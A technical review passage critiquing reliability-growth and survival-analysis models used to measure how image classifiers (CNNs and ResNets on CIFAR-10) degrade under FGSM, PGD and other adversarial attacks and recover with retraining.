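Adding the hazard rates of individual faults is valid only if removing one fault leaves the others' rates unchanged. For conventional software, Lyu cites a 1979 study by Musa that found no significant correlation in failure data from 15 projects. Lyu also mentions an exception, in which one fault prevents the program from reaching code that contains another.

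Retraining violates the assumption, sometimes to the developer's advantage. In the digit experiment by Goodfellow and colleagues, adversarial training removed most FGSM failures together. A model that subtracts one fault per failure would underestimate this gain, and would also fail to account for a change that made many images vulnerable at once.

An attacker who finds one successful method will try it on other images, so failures arrive in bursts. Suppose the attacker finds new methods as a Poisson process with a mean of 3.5 per interval, and each method immediately fools 10 images. The expected number of failures is 35. An NHPP with that mean has a standard deviation of 5.9 and practically no chance of an interval without failures. With the bursts, the standard deviation is 18.7 and the chance of no failures is 3%. The NHPP therefore greatly understates the uncertainty, even though its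 mean is right. Lyu notes that a compound Poisson process, which allows simultaneous failures, can relax this part of the assumption.

### Independent counts in separate intervals

Because the intervals are independent, statisticians can multiply the Poisson probabilities of the observed counts and choose the parameters that make the product largest. In the covariate model, this estimate of ω is the total number of failures divided by the sum of the pᵢ. If testers had found 27 failures in the two intervals of the earlier example, where the pᵢ add up to 0.271, they would estimate ω at about 100.

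Under this assumption, a count above the curve in one interval does not make the next count more likely to fall above or below it. A downward trend does not violate the assumption, because m(t) already includes the trend. Nagaraju and colleagues say that their model has this property by design, but a given set of failures may not have it.

When developers retrain on the images a network has just mislabelled, an unusually bad round gives them more training examples and may push the next count below the curve. Reusing the same test images has the opposite effect, because images that were difficult in one round are likely to be difficult in the next. High counts also follow one another when an attacker works harder after a success or shares the method with others.

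Positive correlation between counts makes forecasts that assume independence look more certain than they are. If ten counts have equal variances and every pair has a correlation of 0.3, the standard deviation of their total is 1.9 times what it would be under independence. Covariates can account for part of the correlation if they record what the attacker did. Otherwise the analyst needs something like the self-exciting process that Lyu describes, in which the failure rate depends on when earlier failures happened.

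### Perfect repair with no new faults

The models above assume that programmers remove each fault as soon as it causes a failure and introduce no new faults in the process, so each failure reduces the number of remaining faults by exactly one. Nafreen, Shi and Fiondella (2024) drop the assumption of immediate repair and model the time between discovering a defect and resolving it. A similar delay occurs with networks, because developers usually collect many failures before retraining, and until then the same weakness can cause failures repeatedly. Analysts of conventional software can discard repeat failures from a known fault, but it is much harder to tell whether two images that a network mislabelled reveal the same weakness.

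Models of imperfect debugging allow repairs to fail or to introduce new faults. In a simple version, each repair introduces γ new faults on average, so the stock shrinks by 1 − γ per failure:

m(t) = [a/(1 − γ)] × (1 − e^(−b(1 − γ)t))

With a = 100 and γ = 0.2, the expected total rises to 125. At γ = 1, each repair introduces as many faults as it removes, so the program keeps failing at its initial rate. Above 1, the failure rate increases.

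The Littlewood–Verrall model treats the failure rate after each repair as a random draw from a gamma distribution with shape α and a second parameter, ψ(i), which normally increases with the number of repairs, i. The mean rate, α/ψ(i), then falls, but any single repair can raise the actual rate. For example, if α = 1 and ψ rises from 10 to 11, the mean rate drops by 9%, but the new rate still has a 48% chance of being higher than the old one.

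This is closer to what happens in retraining, which can correct some labels and spoil others. A difficulty remains, however, that Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, consider decisive for safety-critical systems. Users need the failure rate after the latest change, which may have broken the earlier trend and even raised the rate sharply. The growth model can't reflect this until another failure occurs. Zhao and colleagues therefore recommend growth models for planning tests, where failures are plentiful, and advise against relying on them to show that serious failures are very rare.

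If the attacker adapts to each repair, as Tramèr and colleagues adapted to each defence, γ depends on the attack as well as the repair. A developer who retests a repaired network only with the old attack will see few failures and conclude that γ is close to zero. Someone who uses an attack designed for the repaired network could find the same repair worthless.

### Testing that resembles use

A forecast applies the hazard rate from testing, b or h, to later use. Lyu explains that a fault's rate depends on how many inputs trigger it and how often users supply those inputs, so the rate changes when the pattern of use changes.

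Pai's survey includes a model that allows for incomplete testing. It multiplies the expected number of detectable faults by test coverage, which is the share of potential fault sites in the code that the tests have exercised. This adjustment helps little with a CNN, because nearly every image passes through all of its filters. One test image can therefore exercise the whole program and still reveal almost nothing about how the network treats a different image.

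Retraining the network on the test attacks makes those attacks less representative, because the network gets better at resisting them in particular. The falling failure count may then be weak evidence of its resistance to other attacks, and an attacker in the field can choose attacks that the tests left out.

In the Goel–Okumoto example, 36.8 more failures are expected after 10 intervals, 3.5 of them in the next interval under ordinary use. If an attacker's search raises each fault's hazard rate tenfold, from 0.1 to 1, the expected number in that interval rises to 23.3, and the chance of no failures falls from 3% to less than one in a billion. The covariate model can represent this jump by setting g = 10, but forecasting it requires an estimate of the attacker's future effort, which is as hard to know as q, the share of demands attacked.

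Security testers already use growth models to count vulnerabilities. *Covariate Software Vulnerability Discovery Model to Support Cybersecurity Test & Evaluation*, by Sorrentino, Silva and colleagues, extends this approach to different testing activities, which testers control and can record.

Zheng, Clark and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR*, suggest treating adversarial attacks as a form of accelerated testing, in which engineers stress equipment to make it fail sooner. Converting the result to normal use requires an acceleration factor, the ratio of the lifetime in normal use to the lifetime under stress. For heat, engineers can often calculate this factor from the Arrhenius equation, which relates temperature to the speed of chemical reactions. No comparable physical law exists for perturbation size, and attackers, unlike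 heat, can change their methods.

The assumption is easiest to meet when developers attack their own network on a fixed schedule and forecast only the next rounds of that schedule. Zheng and colleagues describe such an experiment, in which a CIFAR-10 network went through repeated rounds of attack and retraining.

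## Growth models fitted to a CIFAR-10 network attacked and retrained

The experiment began as Faddi's (2023) master's thesis at the University of Massachusetts Dartmouth, *Application of reliability and resilience models to machine learning*. Faddi repeatedly attacked a CNN with FGSM and PGD and retrained it. The attacks increased the number of wrong labels, and retraining reduced it. Faddi, da Mata and colleagues (2024) then presented the method in *Quantitative assessment of machine learning reliability and resilience*, published in the journal *Risk Analysis*. They count every wrong label as a software failure and every retraining as a repair, which lets them apply the covariate growth model that two of them, Nagaraju and Fiondella, had helped develop for conventional programs.

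### The loop of attack and retraining

Zheng and colleagues, who distribute the data in a public repository called DR-AIR, describe four steps:

1. Train the network on 50,000 randomly chosen CIFAR-10 images until it reaches a set accuracy, such as 70%.
2. Attack images from the remaining 10,000 with FGSM and PGD, drawing the perturbation size ε from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1.
3. Mix clean and attacked images, run the network on the mixture, and record the number of wrong labels along with other measurements.
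4. Retrain the network on the mixture and go back to step 2, for about 30 rounds.

Zheng and colleagues call the mixture a "poisoned" dataset. In AI security, poisoning usually means corrupting training data to harm a network, but here the retraining is meant to help it and amounts to adversarial training.

Each round includes 5,000 attacks, divided between FGSM and PGD. If clean images make up the other half of the mixture, each round has 10,000 images. The main data file gives only one failure count per round, so a fall in errors on clean images can hide a rise in errors on attacked ones. For example, if the error on clean images falls from 30% to 15% while the error on attacked images rises from 50% to 60%, the count drops from 4,000 to 3,750 even though the attacks succeed more often.

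The starting accuracy of 70% is also low. RobustBench's ordinary network reaches about 95%, so this one probably has room to improve with more training of any kind. Some of the later fall in failures may therefore come from the extra training rather than from learning to resist attacks. Retraining a control network for 30 rounds on clean images, then attacking it in the same way, would separate the two effects.

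A second file records each failure time as the position of the mislabelled image in the test sequence. If the first image the network mislabels is the 17th, the first failure time is 17. Shuffling the images would change these times without changing the network.

### The covariates

Besides the failure count, the data include a dozen measurements that could serve as covariates. They differ in when an engineer could know them.

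| Measurement | When an engineer knows it |
|---|---|
| Perturbation size ε, share of FGSM attacks, share of PGD attacks, learning rate | Before the round, if the engineer sets them |
| Training accuracy and loss, validation accuracy and loss, memory use | During or after retraining |
| Accuracy, loss and F1 score on the mixed images | After the network has labelled the mixed images |

The learning rate controls how far each training step moves the weights. Each round's retraining comes after its test, so the learning rate can affect only the failures in later rounds. The F1 score combines two kinds of classification error into one number. The FGSM and PGD shares add up to 100%, so a model needs only one of them.

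The measurements in the last row are unsuitable for forecasting because they become available at the same time as the failure count and nearly repeat it. With 10,000 images, an accuracy of 62% means 3,800 failures. Zheng and colleagues reserve accuracy on the mixed images for a separate model of resilience, but they describe the remaining measurements as covariates, including the F1 score and the loss on the same images. Selecting covariates for close fit would tend to favour these two. In their summary of the experiment, Pan and colleagues mention the learning rate, the attack mix and ε as covariates that improved the fit, and an engineer could plan all three in advance.

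### Six baseline hazards

Faddi and colleagues tried six baseline hazards in the covariate model. Each describes how the chance that a hidden failure appears changes from round to round when the covariates have no effect. In their standard forms, with *i* for the round and the other letters for constants that the analyst estimates, they are:

| Baseline hazard | Value in round *i* | Shape |
|---|---|---|
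| Geometric | b | Constant |
| Negative binomial, order two | b²i / (1 + b(i − 1)) | Rises from b² towards b |
| Discrete Weibull, order two | 1 − b^(2i − 1) | Rises towards 1 |
| Discrete Weibull, type III | 1 − e^(−c·i^b) | Rises if b is positive, falls if b is negative |
| S distribution | p(1 − πⁱ) | Rises towards p |
| Truncated logistic | (1 − e^(−1/d)) / (1 + e^(−(i − c)/d)) | Rises along an S-shaped curve |

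For each hazard, they chose covariates by forward stepwise selection, which starts with none and repeatedly adds the one that helps most, until no addition helps enough. They estimated the constants by maximum likelihood on the first 90% of the data and checked the forecasts on the last 10%.

The type III discrete Weibull and truncated logistic hazards gave the two best fits, each with its own set of covariates. Faddi and colleagues report that models with covariates described the discovery of misclassifications more accurately than models without them. Zheng and colleagues plot the two best fits as curves against the cumulative failure count but give no numerical errors, so readers cannot tell from their account how large the improvement was.

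### A model of falling and recovering accuracy

Faddi and colleagues also modelled resilience, meaning how far performance drops under attack and how well it recovers. Here r(t) is the accuracy on the mixed images in round t:

r(t) = r(t − 1) + Δr(t)

Δr(t) = β₀ + β₁x₁(t) + … + βₘxₘ(t)

The covariates x include harmful influences, such as stronger attacks, and restorative ones, such as retraining. The team compared a plain linear regression, a polynomial regression and a linear regression with interactions, which are products of two covariates. The regression with interactions tracked and predicted accuracy best. In its fitted curve, accuracy drops under attack, then recovers and improves as retraining continues.

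An interaction allows the effect of one covariate to depend on another. As an invented example, let P be the share of PGD attacks and suppose that

Δr = 0.05 − 0.10ε − 0.20εP

At ε = 0.5, accuracy stays the same if all attacks are FGSM and falls by 10 percentage points if all are PGD. At ε = 0, the attack mix makes no difference because neither attack changes the image. In a plain linear regression, PGD would have the same effect at every ε.

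However, the model puts no upper limit on predicted accuracy. If the covariates stay constant and accuracy starts at 70% and rises by one percentage point per round, the model predicts 100% after 30 rounds and 105% after 35.

The regression can also attribute the effect of a change in the attack to a change in the network. If the network were never retrained and its accuracy were always 0.7 − 0.5ε, a drop in ε from 0.8 in one round to 0.2 in the next would raise accuracy from 30% to 60%, which would look like a strong recovery. The regression would account for only part of this increase through ε, because it includes only the current value and the increase also depends on the previous one. To measure recovery, the team would need to test the network at the same ε and with the same attack mix before and after each retraining.

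The best regression was compared with only two others, so other kinds of model may predict better. In a thesis on predicting resilience, Alves da Mata (2024) reports that one type of neural network had a prediction error 34 times lower than a classical statistical model. That comparison concerns system performance in general, so the gain may not carry over to an attacked CNN, especially with only 30 data points.

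### The case for growth curves

Faddi and colleagues argue that many studies propose ways to make networks more robust, but few offer a quantitative way to track reliability over time. Their models are meant to track and predict degradation and improvement, and to give engineers an objective way to compare training and testing methods. Pan and colleagues see a similar benefit, because the experiment shows how robustness changes over time, while a benchmark gives a single score.

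This aim is reasonable, because a developer who retrains a network every week wants to know whether the last few rounds helped and whether another ten are worth the computing time. The method is also easy to repeat, since the data and code are public and UMass Dartmouth's *Resilience Engineering* page offers a free tool that fits several resilience regressions and calculates confidence intervals. The page also lists a 2025 follow-up that compares attacked CNNs in different computing environments.

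Comparing two training methods requires the same schedule of images, attacks and perturbation sizes for both. If each run draws its own random perturbation sizes ε, one method may look better only because its attacks were weaker.

Even when two methods are tested on the same schedule, the one with fewer cumulative failures can be the wrong one to choose. Suppose method A has an error rate of 20% for all 30 rounds, while method B has an error rate of 40% for the first 15 rounds and 10% for the last 15. With 10,000 images a round, A accumulates 60,000 failures and B 75,000, and A's curve is lower throughout. But a developer will deploy the network from the final round, and B's makes half as many errors by then, so the recent failure rate is a better basis for the choice.

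### Three rounds to check the forecast

With 30 rounds, the 90/10 split leaves 27 for fitting and three for checking forecasts. Three rounds are too few to distinguish a better model from one that was closer by chance. If two models forecast equally well and their errors are independent from round to round, a given model will still be closer in all three rounds one time in eight.

Stepwise selection adds to the problem. Without accuracy on the mixed images, eleven candidate covariates remain. They can form 2,048 sets, which combine with the six hazards to give 12,288 possible models. Forward selection tries only a small fraction of these, but with 27 data points a covariate can still easily seem useful by chance. If none of the eleven had an effect and each had an independent 5% chance of seeming useful, at least one would seem useful 43% of the time. In the conventional software data that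 Nagaraju and colleagues analysed, one choice of covariate almost tripled the forecast error compared with using none.

Plots of cumulative failures make forecasts look better than they are. Suppose a network makes 3,000 errors in every round, and a model fitted to the first 27 of 30 rounds predicts 2,500 for each of the last three. Each prediction is 17% too low, but the predicted cumulative total is 88,500 instead of 90,000, a gap of less than 2% that a reader would hardly see on the plot. Plotting failures per round would expose the error. So would comparing the model with the simplest forecast, that each round will repeat the one before, which is exactly right in this example.

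The Poisson assumption can also make the estimates look too precise. A Poisson count with a mean of 3,000 has a standard deviation of about 55. If changes in ε and in the weights make the true error rate vary from round to round with a standard deviation of five percentage points, the standard deviation of the count is about 500, roughly nine times the Poisson figure. Covariates may explain some of this variation. Pan and colleagues recommend widening the standard errors to allow for the rest, and show with vehicle data that doing so can make an apparent improvement disappear.

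### Errors that retraining does not remove

The model's total number of failures, ω, can be finite only if the number of failures per round falls towards zero. Other retraining experiments suggest that it often settles well above zero. In *A constrained optimization approach to improve robustness of neural networks* (2024), a small CNN correctly labelled 33.39% of CIFAR-10 images attacked with FGSM and 30.50% of those attacked with PGD. After repeated fine-tuning with up to 50 attacked images, these figures rose to 42.35% and 43.86%. The network still mislabelled more than half of the attacked images, although 50 is very few and a larger set might have helped more.

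Durán, Martínez-Fernández and colleagues (2022) retrained CNNs with FGSM images in *Guiding the retraining of convolutional neural networks against adversarial inputs*. The later journal version adds CIFAR-10, with a test set that combines original and attacked images, similar to the mix in Faddi's loop. Retraining raised the best accuracy from 57.7% to 66.9%, so the network still misclassified about a third of the images. On German traffic signs, the best accuracy rose from 84.8% to 97.5%, so the remaining error depends heavily on the task.

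The same variation appears in *Universal adversarial attacks on deep neural networks for medical image classification*, which tested retraining against universal perturbations, single patterns that each fool a network on many images. After five rounds of retraining, the share of fooled images fell from 70.2% to 13.1% for retinal scans and from 81.7% to 46.7% for chest X-rays, but hardly fell for skin lesions. Despite the improvement on retinal scans, the network still put about 40% of the normal ones in a disease category.

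The best network on RobustBench would make about 1,630 errors on 5,000 clean and 5,000 attacked images at the benchmark's perturbation limit, which suggests roughly how low the count could go. FGSM and PGD are weaker than the benchmark's full set of attacks, so they might cause somewhat fewer errors, but larger perturbations would cause more. If every round of Faddi's loop used that network, the cumulative count would still rise by a similar amount each round.

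If the error rate stays at 30%, each round of 10,000 images adds 3,000 failures, and the cumulative count rises in a straight line to 90,000 after 30 rounds. Because the line never levels off, no finite total fits it. With a constant baseline hazard and no covariates, the maximum-likelihood estimate of ω is therefore infinite. Lyu reported that this can happen with exponential models.

A rising hazard can hide the problem, because a growing share of a shrinking stock can give a constant number of failures. If the total, ω, is 100,000, the model can produce 3,000 failures in each of 30 rounds with a hazard that climbs from 3% in the first round to 23% in the last. If ω is 1,000,000, a hazard that rises from 0.30% to 0.33% gives the same counts. Both totals fit the data equally well, but if failures continue at the same pace, the stock runs out in round 34 under the smaller total and in round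 334 under the larger one. Good fits from flexible hazards, such as the type III Weibull and the truncated logistic, are therefore weak evidence that a finite total exists.

### What the fitted total measures

The expected number of failures in a round is the number of images multiplied by the error rate. An engineer who tests the same network on 20,000 images a round instead of 10,000 will find about twice as many failures and estimate a total about twice as large, even though the network is no less reliable.

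The count also includes repeats, because the attacked images come from only 10,000 originals. If the clean images come from those same originals, the average original has failed nine times after 90,000 failures. In a growth model, a fault disappears after its first failure, but here the same picture of a deer can cause a failure in every round, with a new perturbation each time.

Covariates cannot correct the total because they affect only how quickly failures appear. Suppose the total ω is 100,000 and the baseline hazard is 3%. An ordinary first round produces 3,000 failures and an ordinary second round produces 2,910. If a stronger attack sets the multiplier g to 2 in the first round, that round produces 5,910 failures, and the forecast for an ordinary second round falls to 2,823. The model assumes that the stronger attack removed failures that would otherwise have appeared later, which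 is true only if retraining fixed each of them. If retraining achieved nothing, an ordinary second round would produce as many failures as an ordinary first round. This assumption could be tested directly by checking in the data whether rounds with large perturbations are followed by fewer failures at a fixed ε.

The total therefore depends on the network, the retraining method and the test schedule, and a user who has only the finished network cannot separate their effects.

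Zheng and colleagues discuss another kind of model that avoids an assumed total. In a logistic regression, each image either passes or fails, and the covariates change its probability of failure, e:

ln(e / (1 − e)) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + βₘxₘ

The model treats the number of images as the number of trials, so doubling it makes the estimates more precise without changing the expected error rate. The predicted rate stays between 0 and 1. If the round number is a covariate, its coefficient shows whether the network is improving after allowing for ε and the attack mix. The model still needs an adjustment because images from the same round share the same network, but it can describe an error rate that levels off at 30% without assuming a set of hidden failures.

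### Perturbations that may erase the picture

The effect of an ε between 0 and 1 depends on the pixel scale, which Zheng and colleagues do not state. If colour values run from 0 to 255, the largest attack changes each value by one step, which is too small to notice and an eighth of the limit in RobustBench's main ranking. If they run from 0 to 1, as the range of ε suggests, the largest attack can turn black into white.

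On the 0-to-1 scale, only about 3% of the uniform draws fall within the benchmark's limit of 8/255. *Evaluating a Simple Retraining Strategy as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks* (2020) used FGSM at ε = 0.07 and found the changes to CIFAR-10 images visible because the pictures are so small. About 93% of the draws exceed 0.07. A person may still recognise a truck after a visible change, but recognition becomes impossible well before ε reaches 1.

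At ε = 0.5, an attacker can turn every image into the same grey square, because no colour value is more than 0.5 from the middle of the scale. A person shown that square could only guess among the ten classes. Half of the draws of ε are large enough to allow this. PGD and FGSM do not aim for grey, but their results at such sizes may be just as unrecognisable. With FGSM at ε = 1, if the software keeps colour values within the valid range, nearly every value becomes 0 or 1, depending only on the sign of the gradient.

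It makes little sense to count a wrong label on such a picture as a software failure because, as Galloway and colleagues argued, the original label may no longer be correct. Retraining on the picture may also cause problems. The gradient depends on the correct label, so its signs may contain clues to that label, and the network could learn to recognise the pattern left by the attack instead of the object. Its failure count would then fall even though it had become no better at recognising trucks.

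The dataset includes several scenarios with different ranges of ε, so an analyst can avoid this problem by choosing a range in which people still label the images correctly. The result then applies only to that range. Pan and colleagues therefore define failure in this experiment as a misclassification within a stated attack family and range of ε.

### Images and attacks left out of retraining

The 50,000 training images and the 10,000 images used for the attacks make up all of CIFAR-10. After the first retraining, the network may have been trained on every original image in the dataset, and later rounds attack images whose labels it has already learned. Fewer failures could then mean that the network has memorised these images. The validation accuracy would help detect this if the validation images were kept out of every retraining, but Zheng and colleagues do not explain how they chose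 these images. Holding back 2,000 of the 10,000 images from the start, and running new attacks on them in each round, would give a cleaner measure of improvement.

New attacks pose a harder problem. Durán and colleagues acknowledge that using only FGSM limits their study. Faddi and colleagues use both FGSM and PGD, but both attacks follow the gradient of the loss, so a network could appear to improve against them just by making this gradient misleading. For the 2019 network that Croce and Hein tested, switching from the weakest of their four attacks to the strongest would raise the number of misclassified images from 3,040 to 7,090 out of 10,000, with no change to the network.

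A covariate for attack type can represent such a jump only after the data include that attack, because the model estimates the coefficient from past rounds. The three rounds kept for prediction do not show whether the forecasts extend to new attacks, since they use FGSM and PGD again. To test this, the team could fit the model to rounds with FGSM alone and predict failures under PGD, then repeat the test with an attack that uses no gradients.

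## Time until a successful attack on ResNet classifiers

Growth models follow a network through repeated repairs, but for a network that stays unchanged, analysts can measure how much computing time an attacker needs to fool it. Cryptographers judge ciphers similarly, calling one broken if an attack takes a feasible amount of time. *A Training Rate and Survival Heuristic for Inference and Robustness Evaluation (TRASHFIRE)* (Meyers, Saleh Sedghpour and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to ResNets, a family of CNNs with shortcut connections that make very deep networks trainable. It uses survival analysis, a method from medicine and engineering that describes how long patients live or motors run.

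### Survival time and censoring

Let T be the computing time until the network mislabels an attacked image. The survival function S(t) is the probability that this has not happened by time t:

S(t) = P(T ≥ t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ h(u) du)

Here h is the hazard rate. If h is constant at 0.5 per second, 37% (e⁻¹) of the images survive for two seconds.

Most attacks stop before they have succeeded on every image. For the remaining images, the analyst knows only that T, the time until a successful attack, is longer than the time spent. Statisticians call this censoring. The fitted parameters maximise the likelihood, which is a product with one factor per image. That factor is the failure density, h(t)·S(t), if the attack succeeded at time t, and S(t) if it stopped at time t without succeeding.

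Suppose an attacker spends up to one second on each of 100 images, fools the network on 60 of them after 0.4 seconds on average, and gives up on the other 40. If the hazard is constant, the estimated rate is the number of successful attacks divided by the total time, 60/(24 + 40), or 0.94 per second. The mean survival time is then 1.07 seconds. Leaving out the 40 images where the attack failed would give a mean of 0.4 seconds and make the network look far weaker than it is.

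### Cox and accelerated failure time models

Survival time may depend on covariates, such as perturbation size or the number of layers. The Cox proportional hazards model multiplies the hazard by a factor that depends on them:

h(t) = h₀(t) · exp(θ₁x₁ + … + θₚxₚ)

Analysts can estimate the coefficients θ without choosing a formula for the baseline hazard h₀.

An accelerated failure time (AFT) model stretches or compresses time instead:

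S(t) = S₀(t/φ), with φ = exp(θ₁x₁ + … + θₚxₚ)

If φ = 2, every stage of the survival curve arrives twice as late. An AFT model usually needs a formula for the baseline curve S₀, and a common choice is the Weibull distribution. *Time-To-Inconsistency*, which applies the same models to attacks on language models, gives it in a convenient form, with the covariates inside the scale λ:

S(t) = exp(−(t/λ)ᵏ), with λ = exp(θ₀ + θ₁x₁ + … + θₚxₚ)

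The hazard falls over time if the shape parameter k is below 1, as it would if the images easiest to attack failed first, and rises if k is above 1. If k = 1, the hazard is constant and the distribution is exponential.

For example, if k = 0.5 and λ = 4 seconds, 61% of the images survive the first second. If x₁ = 1 represents a stronger attack and θ₁ = −1.39, that attack divides λ by four. Only 37% of the images then survive the first second, the same share that survives four seconds of the weaker attack. The median survival time drops from 1.9 seconds to 0.5, and the mean from 8 seconds to 2. The hazard at any given time only doubles, because it is multiplied by 4ᵏ.

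Meyers and colleagues describe an AFT coefficient as a multiple of the failure risk, which confuses these two effects. They also divide time by φ in their general formula but multiply by it in their Weibull formula, which reverses the sign of every coefficient. In their plotted results, a positive coefficient means longer survival.

### The ResNet experiments

The team trained ResNets of five depths, from 18 to 152 layers, on CIFAR-10, on CIFAR-100 and on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They varied the learning rate and trained for between 10 and 100 passes through the data. Some networks had no defence. Others had one of four that change only the inputs or outputs:

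- adding random noise to half of the training images
- adding random noise when the network classifies an image
- refusing to give a label when the network's confidence is low
- storing colour values with a different number of bits

The six attacks included PGD and the fast gradient method, a general form of FGSM. DeepFool searches for the nearest boundary between two classes, and HopSkipJump uses only the labels the network returns. Of the other two, one searches for changes to a few pixels and the other for changes below a set threshold. The team limited the iterative attacks to ten steps.

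The team randomly split each dataset ten times, using 80% of the images for training. For each attack, they chose 100 of the remaining images, with equal numbers from every class, which meant one image per class for CIFAR-100. They measured all times on Nvidia V100 graphics processors.

Perturbation sizes for the gradient attacks ranged from 0.001 to 1 standard deviation of the pixel values. In CIFAR-10, one standard deviation is about a quarter of the full colour scale, so under the L∞ norm, five of the nine sizes exceed RobustBench's limit of 8/255.

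### How well the models fit

The team fitted several survival models to 80% of the results and tested them on the other 20%. Concordance measures how well a model ranks survival times. It is the share of comparable pairs in which the case with the longer predicted time did last longer, so guessing scores 0.5. Calibration error is the average gap between predicted and observed failure probabilities. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) rewards close fit and penalises extra parameters, and lower values are better. For CIFAR-10, the results were:

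| Model | Concordance, test data | Calibration error, test data | AIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weibull | 0.92 | 0.02 | 90,500 |
| Exponential | 0.86 | 0.19 | 79,300 |
| Log-logistic | 0.92 | 0.08 | 97,900 |
| Log-normal | 0.91 | 0.26 | 114,000 |
| Generalised gamma | 0.52 | 0.17 | Not given |
| Cox | 0.92 | Not given | Not given |

Meyers and colleagues chose the Weibull model for its low calibration error of 0.02. However, they measured each model's calibration at whichever time between 0 and 10 seconds showed its best fit, so this figure is favourable.

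The AIC values indicate a fitting problem. An exponential model is a Weibull model with k = 1, so the Weibull can't fit worse than the exponential on the same data and covariates. Its AIC could be higher by at most 2, the penalty for one extra parameter, but the reported gap is about 11,200. The two models must have differed in their data, covariates or fitting procedure, or the software failed to find the best Weibull parameters. The generalised gamma fit probably failed too, because that model includes the Weibull as a special case but ranked survival times little better than chance.

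The concordance of 0.92 is less impressive than it looks because the covariates include the attack's name, and some attacks take much longer than others. If the six attacks were equally common and their running times never overlapped, a model using only the attack's name would rank five-sixths of the pairs correctly and order the rest at random. Its concordance would be about 0.92 without any information about the network.

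An earlier version of the study, *A Systematic Approach to Robustness Modelling for Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Meyers, Saleh Sedghpour and colleagues, 2024), reported concordance of only 0.77 to 0.79 for CIFAR-100. The expected time also depended heavily on the chosen distribution. The Weibull and log-normal distributions gave similar median survival times, 79 and 73, but means of 578 and 4,737. The means differ because of the long right tail, where there are few observations to determine which curve is correct.

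### Deeper networks and slower attacks

Attacks took longer to succeed against deeper ResNets, mainly because these networks took longer to classify an image. A gradient attack runs the network at every step, so a slower network slows the attack. When the Weibull model included classification time as a covariate, the number of layers had little effect of its own.

Other changes helped little or did harm. More training passes tended to shorten survival, as did higher accuracy on clean images. No defence consistently outperformed the undefended network, and even with the best settings, most attacks succeeded on roughly 75% of the images.

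A deeper network slows an attacker down, but the added time does not make the classification of any image harder to change. Suppose a developer adds a 50-millisecond pause to each classification. A ten-step attack now takes at least half a second longer, so the estimated survival time rises even though the attack succeeds on the same images. An attacker with a copy of the network could delete the pause. The attacker can't delete the delay caused by extra layers, but can shorten it with faster hardware.

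### Training time compared with attack time

Meyers and colleagues combine the two sides' costs in the training rate and survival heuristic, or TRASH score:

TRASH = (training time per image) / (expected attack time per image)

They consider a network broken if its score is well above 1, because fooling it on an image then takes much less time than training it on one.

Suppose a developer trains a network on 48,000 images for 50 passes, which takes 2,400 seconds in total, or 50 milliseconds per image. If an attack takes 10 milliseconds per image, the score is 5. The total times differ by much more, because attacking 100 images takes one second and training takes 2,400 times as long.

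An attacker can therefore have a large advantage even when the score is below 1. If the attack took 100 milliseconds per image, the score would be 0.5, but attacking 100 images would still take only ten seconds. This may explain a contradiction in the published version of the study, reprinted in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a doctoral thesis at Umeå University (Meyers, 2025). The discussion states that every ResNet configuration met the minimum requirement, but the conclusion states that all of them failed it. The discussion adds that training needs thousands of images, while attacks succeed with only 100.

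The score also has an economic weakness. A developer pays for training once and may then use the network for years. An attacker decides whether to proceed by comparing the cost of the attack with the expected gain, and the developer's training cost affects neither. The score could still help a developer decide whether more training is worth the money, which is one of the uses the team proposes.

### The effect of hardware

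A follow-up, *A Cost-Aware Approach to Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks* (Meyers, Saleh Sedghpour and colleagues, 2024), compared three graphics processors on a research budget of $1,000. The V100 cost $2.55 an hour, the older P100 $1.60 and the L4, which Nvidia markets for running networks rather than training them, $0.81. The team ran 1,000 trials for each combination of processor and dataset, using one network design and only the fast gradient method.

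Concordance on test data was 0.83 for all three AFT models, and their calibration errors were about 1%. The time the network took to classify an image affected survival about as much as perturbation size did. The number of training passes had no noticeable effect, although it did in the first study. The choice of processor changed survival time by about 20% either way, and survival times were longest on the L4.

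The team concludes that the L4 is cheaper and more robust. The price difference is clear, but the gain in robustness is less certain. The team also used the L4 to test inputs stored with different numbers of bits, so the processor's effect may include an effect of input precision. Attackers can also choose their own processors, so a longer survival time on the developer's machine offers little protection.

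The attack in this study reduced accuracy to about the level of random guessing, roughly 10% on the ten-class datasets and 1% on CIFAR-100. If nearly every run ends with the same success rate, the main difference left for the survival model to explain is how long the attack software took. Classification time predicts this duration well because the software has to run the network to compute each gradient.

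The two studies also define training time differently. In the first, it is the total time divided by the number of images. The follow-up's formula also divides by the number of passes. In the earlier example with 50 passes, this would reduce the training time from 50 milliseconds to 1 and the TRASH score from 5 to 0.1, so the network would count as acceptable instead of broken.

### One time for the whole batch

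The software attacks images in batches, so Meyers and colleagues did not observe when each image failed. Instead, they divided the batch's processing time by the number of images and used the result as the failure time for every image in the batch. They acknowledge that some images are almost certainly easier to attack than others, but expect the differences to average out over 100 images. They take the good fit of their models as a sign that assuming equal times matters little.

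But the fit can't test this assumption, because the data don't show when each attack succeeded. The recorded time is how long the attack program ran, whether it fooled the network on its first step or its last. This can make a more successful attack look less dangerous. Suppose the fast gradient method takes 1 millisecond per image and fools the network on 60 of 100 images, while PGD takes 10 milliseconds and fools it on 90. With a constant hazard, the expected survival time is 100/60, or 1.7 milliseconds, under the fast gradient method and 1,000/90, or 11.1 milliseconds, under PGD. The network seems almost seven times as durable against PGD, even though PGD fools it on more images.

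For iterative attacks, recording the step at which the classifier first mislabels each image would solve this problem. The fast gradient method usually takes only one step, so a success rate describes it just as well.

Meyers and colleagues also confuse a rate with a probability when they set the hazard at the end of the attack approximately equal to the share of images fooled. The two can't be equal in general, because the hazard's value depends on the unit of time. If 90% of images have failed after two seconds and the hazard is constant, it is 1.15 per second, or 69 per minute, while the share fooled is 90% in either unit. That share corresponds to 1 − S(t), which is the relation the follow-up uses when it checks calibration. The mistake may not have affected the fitted models, which came from a standard software package.

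### Repeated images and networks

The tens of thousands of experiments amount to a smaller sample than their number suggests, because they reuse the same material. If all configurations share the ten data splits, the attacks on each dataset use at most 1,000 different images. Many attacks, at many perturbation sizes, may also target the same trained network. An image that is easy to attack in one run will probably be easy to attack in others, so the results are clustered rather than independent.

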